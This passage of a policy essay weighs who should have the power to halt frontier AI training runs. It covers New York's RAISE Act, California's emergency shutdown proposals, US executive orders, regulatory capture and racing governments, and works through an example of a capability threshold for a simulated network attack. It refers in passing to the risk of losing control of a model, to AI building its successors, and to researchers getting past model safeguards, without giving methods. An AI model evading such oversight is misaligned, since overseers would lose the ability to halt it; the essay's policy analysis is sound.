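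New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office called DIGIT inside the state's financial regulator. Developers pay for it through assessments, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and must send it quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk. But the amended text from the New York State Senate still requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its own safety framework. The state can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeated violations but can't order a shutdown. The governor was considering emergency shutdown mechanisms in September, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT made its first full-time hire that month. A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help DIGIT review the frameworks and will evaluate models independently,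 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the opposite problem. They have more experience of testing, but they need developers' agreement to test their models and cannot block a release. Each also belongs to a department that promotes its country's technology industry, and the American one has an explicit duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

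| Authority | Can it block or withdraw a release? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, in the EU | Disputed and untested |
| New York's DIGIT | No | No |
| UK and US institutes | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | It has used export licences to hold models back | No clear power |
| California, if its proposals become law | Yes, in an emergency | Probably |

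None of the authorities in the table has a clear existing power to stop a training run. California's government proposed one in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could go to court but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

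Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the same proposals would apply safety standards throughout training and let the state cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The proposals also meet several of the other conditions. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists revocable state licences for auditors, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and the possibility that officials would assign auditors to developers. The legislature would have to pass all of this.

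Governments could also restrict training indirectly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to the Los Angeles Times that they could limit developers' access to the electricity and water that data centres need. This would work even if a company ignored its regulator, but cutting the power to a data centre would also stop everything else running there.

### Ignorance, capture and delay

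The most common objection to a public authority is that it won't understand the technology. The FAA delegated its checks to Boeing for this reason, even though it had been certifying aircraft for decades. In July the EU announced 38 extra staff for its AI Office, which is not many when one investigation can produce over a thousand long transcripts. But the NRC shows that a regulator can build knowledge. It stations its own inspectors at nearly every nuclear plant and moves each one on after at most seven years, so they know the plant well but stay independent of it. Embedded evaluators who worked for a government could do the same.

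An authority can also decide whether a test result meets a threshold without knowing how to build a model. But it needs enough experts to notice when a developer has chosen a weak test. The developer should probably keep running most of the tests, because its knowledge is hardest to replace for that task.

Capture is a more serious worry. In May 2026 the White House planned a voluntary order, with no penalties, asking developers to share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, writes that industry objections, made by phone in the hours before the planned signing, stopped the order. If companies can defeat a voluntary rule this way, they will lobby much harder against an authority that can stop their training runs.

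Moving a decision to government doesn't prevent this kind of pressure, but government can make it easier to see. An authority could disclose its meetings with developers and publish its technical staff's recommendations even when its leaders reject them. If the FAA had been required to do this, it wouldn't have taken a congressional investigation to reveal that Boeing had gotten specialists overruled. Limits on switching jobs between the authority and developers also help, although a long ban on working for a developer would make it harder to recruit experts.

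Regulators may also wait too long before letting work resume. The public blames a regulator for a disaster it failed to prevent but rarely notices the benefits lost to a needless delay. After Fukushima, Japan burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, which caused more deaths than the accident did. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors for economic reasons.

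An AI authority could make the same mistake with a model that might have sped up medical research. The easiest protection is a time limit. If a halt expires unless the authority publishes new reasons for extending it, officials can't keep a developer waiting by doing nothing.

### When the government is racing too

The strongest objection to a public authority is that governments also want to win. The AEC promoted nuclear power partly because the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. Moving the promoters to another agency in 1974 made the safety staff more independent of them, but both groups still worked for the same president and relied on the same Congress for money.

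The American government's reasoning in 2026 was often about China. Trump postponed the May order because it might shrink the country's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June asked companies for a review period of up to 30 days instead of 90. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, when the heads of several developers asked for a slower pace, Trump called the appeals a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His Treasury secretary said America couldn't pause because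 China would not pause.

A federal regulator whom this president could fire at will would therefore have had good reason not to order a halt. On that evidence, some developers were more willing to slow down in the autumn of 2026 than their government was. Letting the government decide for them at that time could have made development faster.

The earlier model shows how this can happen. Suppose a quarter of the $10,000 billion of harm would fall on the developer's own country, which would also receive $15 billion of the $20 billion in benefits. A government that cared only about its own citizens, and wasn't racing other countries, would stop when the risk passed 15/2,500, or 0.6%. This is above society's 0.2% but well below the developer's 3%. If the government also fears losing its lead to another country, and values that loss at $60 billion, its stopping point rises to 3%, the same as the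 developer's. At $100 billion, it rises to 4.6%.

However, the size of the loss depends on whom the government is stopping. If one American company pauses while the others continue, most of the customers it loses go to other American companies, so the country's lead barely shrinks unless that company is far ahead. A government racing other countries could therefore be a reasonable judge of whether to stop a single company's training run, but it is a much worse judge of whether to halt the whole national industry, which is the kind of slowdown the developers were asking for.

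Governments that race do sometimes hold a model back. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers got past their safeguards. Representative Ted Lieu complained that the department had to use an export law to keep the models from the public for a while, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). But export controls are designed to keep dangerous tools away from foreigners, and they do nothing to slow the training of the next model, which the government may want for itself. The draft order in May would have had the National Security Agency evaluate new models in secret, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. An agency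 that uses AI for hacking might see a good score on a hacking test as a reason to continue.

Elections can also change a government's view. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk describes. Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. But Homeland Security is a cabinet department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and the bill would not change that.

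### Splitting the power and adding overseers

A country could have an independent body determine and publish whether a model had crossed the threshold, and leave the longer-term consequences to elected leaders. The president could still let the work continue by signing a public explanation. This requirement wouldn't stop a president who thinks safety warnings are a conspiracy, but it would make it harder for an unsure president to let the work continue. Voters would also learn about the danger before an accident, unlike the passengers who flew on the Boeing 737 MAX in early 2019.

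Several independent overseers would make it harder for one racing government to suppress a finding. Suppose three authorities examine the same dangerous model and each has a 40% chance of missing the danger. If their judgements are independent, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, and any of them can order a halt, the chance of a needless halt rises from 5% to about 14%.

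The 737 MAX shows that having many regulators adds little protection unless they judge independently. Other countries' regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the plane. When they began to judge for themselves after the second crash, they grounded it within days and left the FAA isolated. Several AI authorities that all read the same developer's summary would be no better than one. Each would need its own access and some tests of its own.

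Other governments can also put pressure on an overseer. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google in the summer of 2026, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Fear of a similar response might make the Commission hesitate to keep the best American model out of Europe. A developer could also finish training in America and sell elsewhere. American states are closer to the developers, but Congress could override their laws.

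International bodies have a poor record of forcing governments to separate the promoter from the regulator. Japan violated at least the spirit of the Convention on Nuclear Safety for years, and the treaty had no way to make it comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear material and report what it finds, but it can't close a plant.

An international body could still help by measuring whether each country has really stopped and publishing the results, since countries that distrust each other won't accept each other's findings about themselves. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of civil society organisations has asked EU leaders to support it, according to Uuk. If such a board could confirm that Chinese and American developers were both observing a limit, it would weaken the argument that stopping means losing. The board would need access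 to data centres in both countries, which neither government has agreed to give.

### One threshold, six decisions

Suppose that in 2028 an independent American agency meets all eight conditions. A developer is 40 days into a 100-day training run. The agency has written a rule that training must stop when a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least half its attempts.

The developer tests the unfinished model, which succeeds in three of ten attempts. An auditor assigned by the agency gives the model better tools, and it succeeds in five of ten. Under today's arrangements, the developer could reasonably prefer its own result. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. If the model's true success rate with the auditor's tools were 40%, it would still have about a 37% chance of succeeding five or more times.

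The agency therefore orders 100 more attempts with the auditor's tools, and the model succeeds in 56. If its true success rate were 40%, it would succeed 50 or more times in only about 3% of such tests. The agency gives the developer a day to point out errors in the test, then finds that the model has crossed the threshold and halts the run for 14 days. The developer can appeal to a court, but the run must stay halted during the appeal. To extend the halt, the agency must publish a new decision, and the president can override a decision only in writing.

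To restart, the developer has to show that its security can contain the model, and the auditor tries to break that security. If the agency doesn't reply to a restart request within five days, the halt lapses.

| Decision | Who holds it now | Who holds it in the example | What the transfer costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the trigger | Developer | Congress sets the level of harm, and the agency chooses the test after consulting developers | The rule takes longer to write, and the test may be out of date by 2028 |
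| Measuring | Mostly the developer | Developer, with an assigned auditor repeating the important tests | More people see the company's secrets, and the tests take longer |
| Making the finding | Developer | Agency | Its officials know the model less well and may misread a result |
| Choosing the consequence | Developer | Agency for 14 days at a time, subject to a court and a written presidential override | Idle computers, lost ground to rivals, and sometimes a needless halt |
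| Disclosing the evidence | Developer | Agency publishes the scores and its reasons, and withholds the attack methods | Rivals learn how capable the model is, which can make them race harder |
| Amending the rule | Developer | Agency, with looser rules applying only to runs that start later | A badly written rule binds the current run unless a court intervenes |

If the halt costs $10 million a day, the total is $140 million. With the same $10 trillion of possible harm, the halt is worth it to society if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one in 70,000. The developer, which bears a tenth of the harm, would need a reduction of about one in 7,000 to choose the halt, and a larger one if it expected to lose customers to rivals.

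The developer could still have stopped on day 30 without a finding or anyone's permission. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because of a suspicion, and an agency that had to justify its orders in court would often be slower to act.
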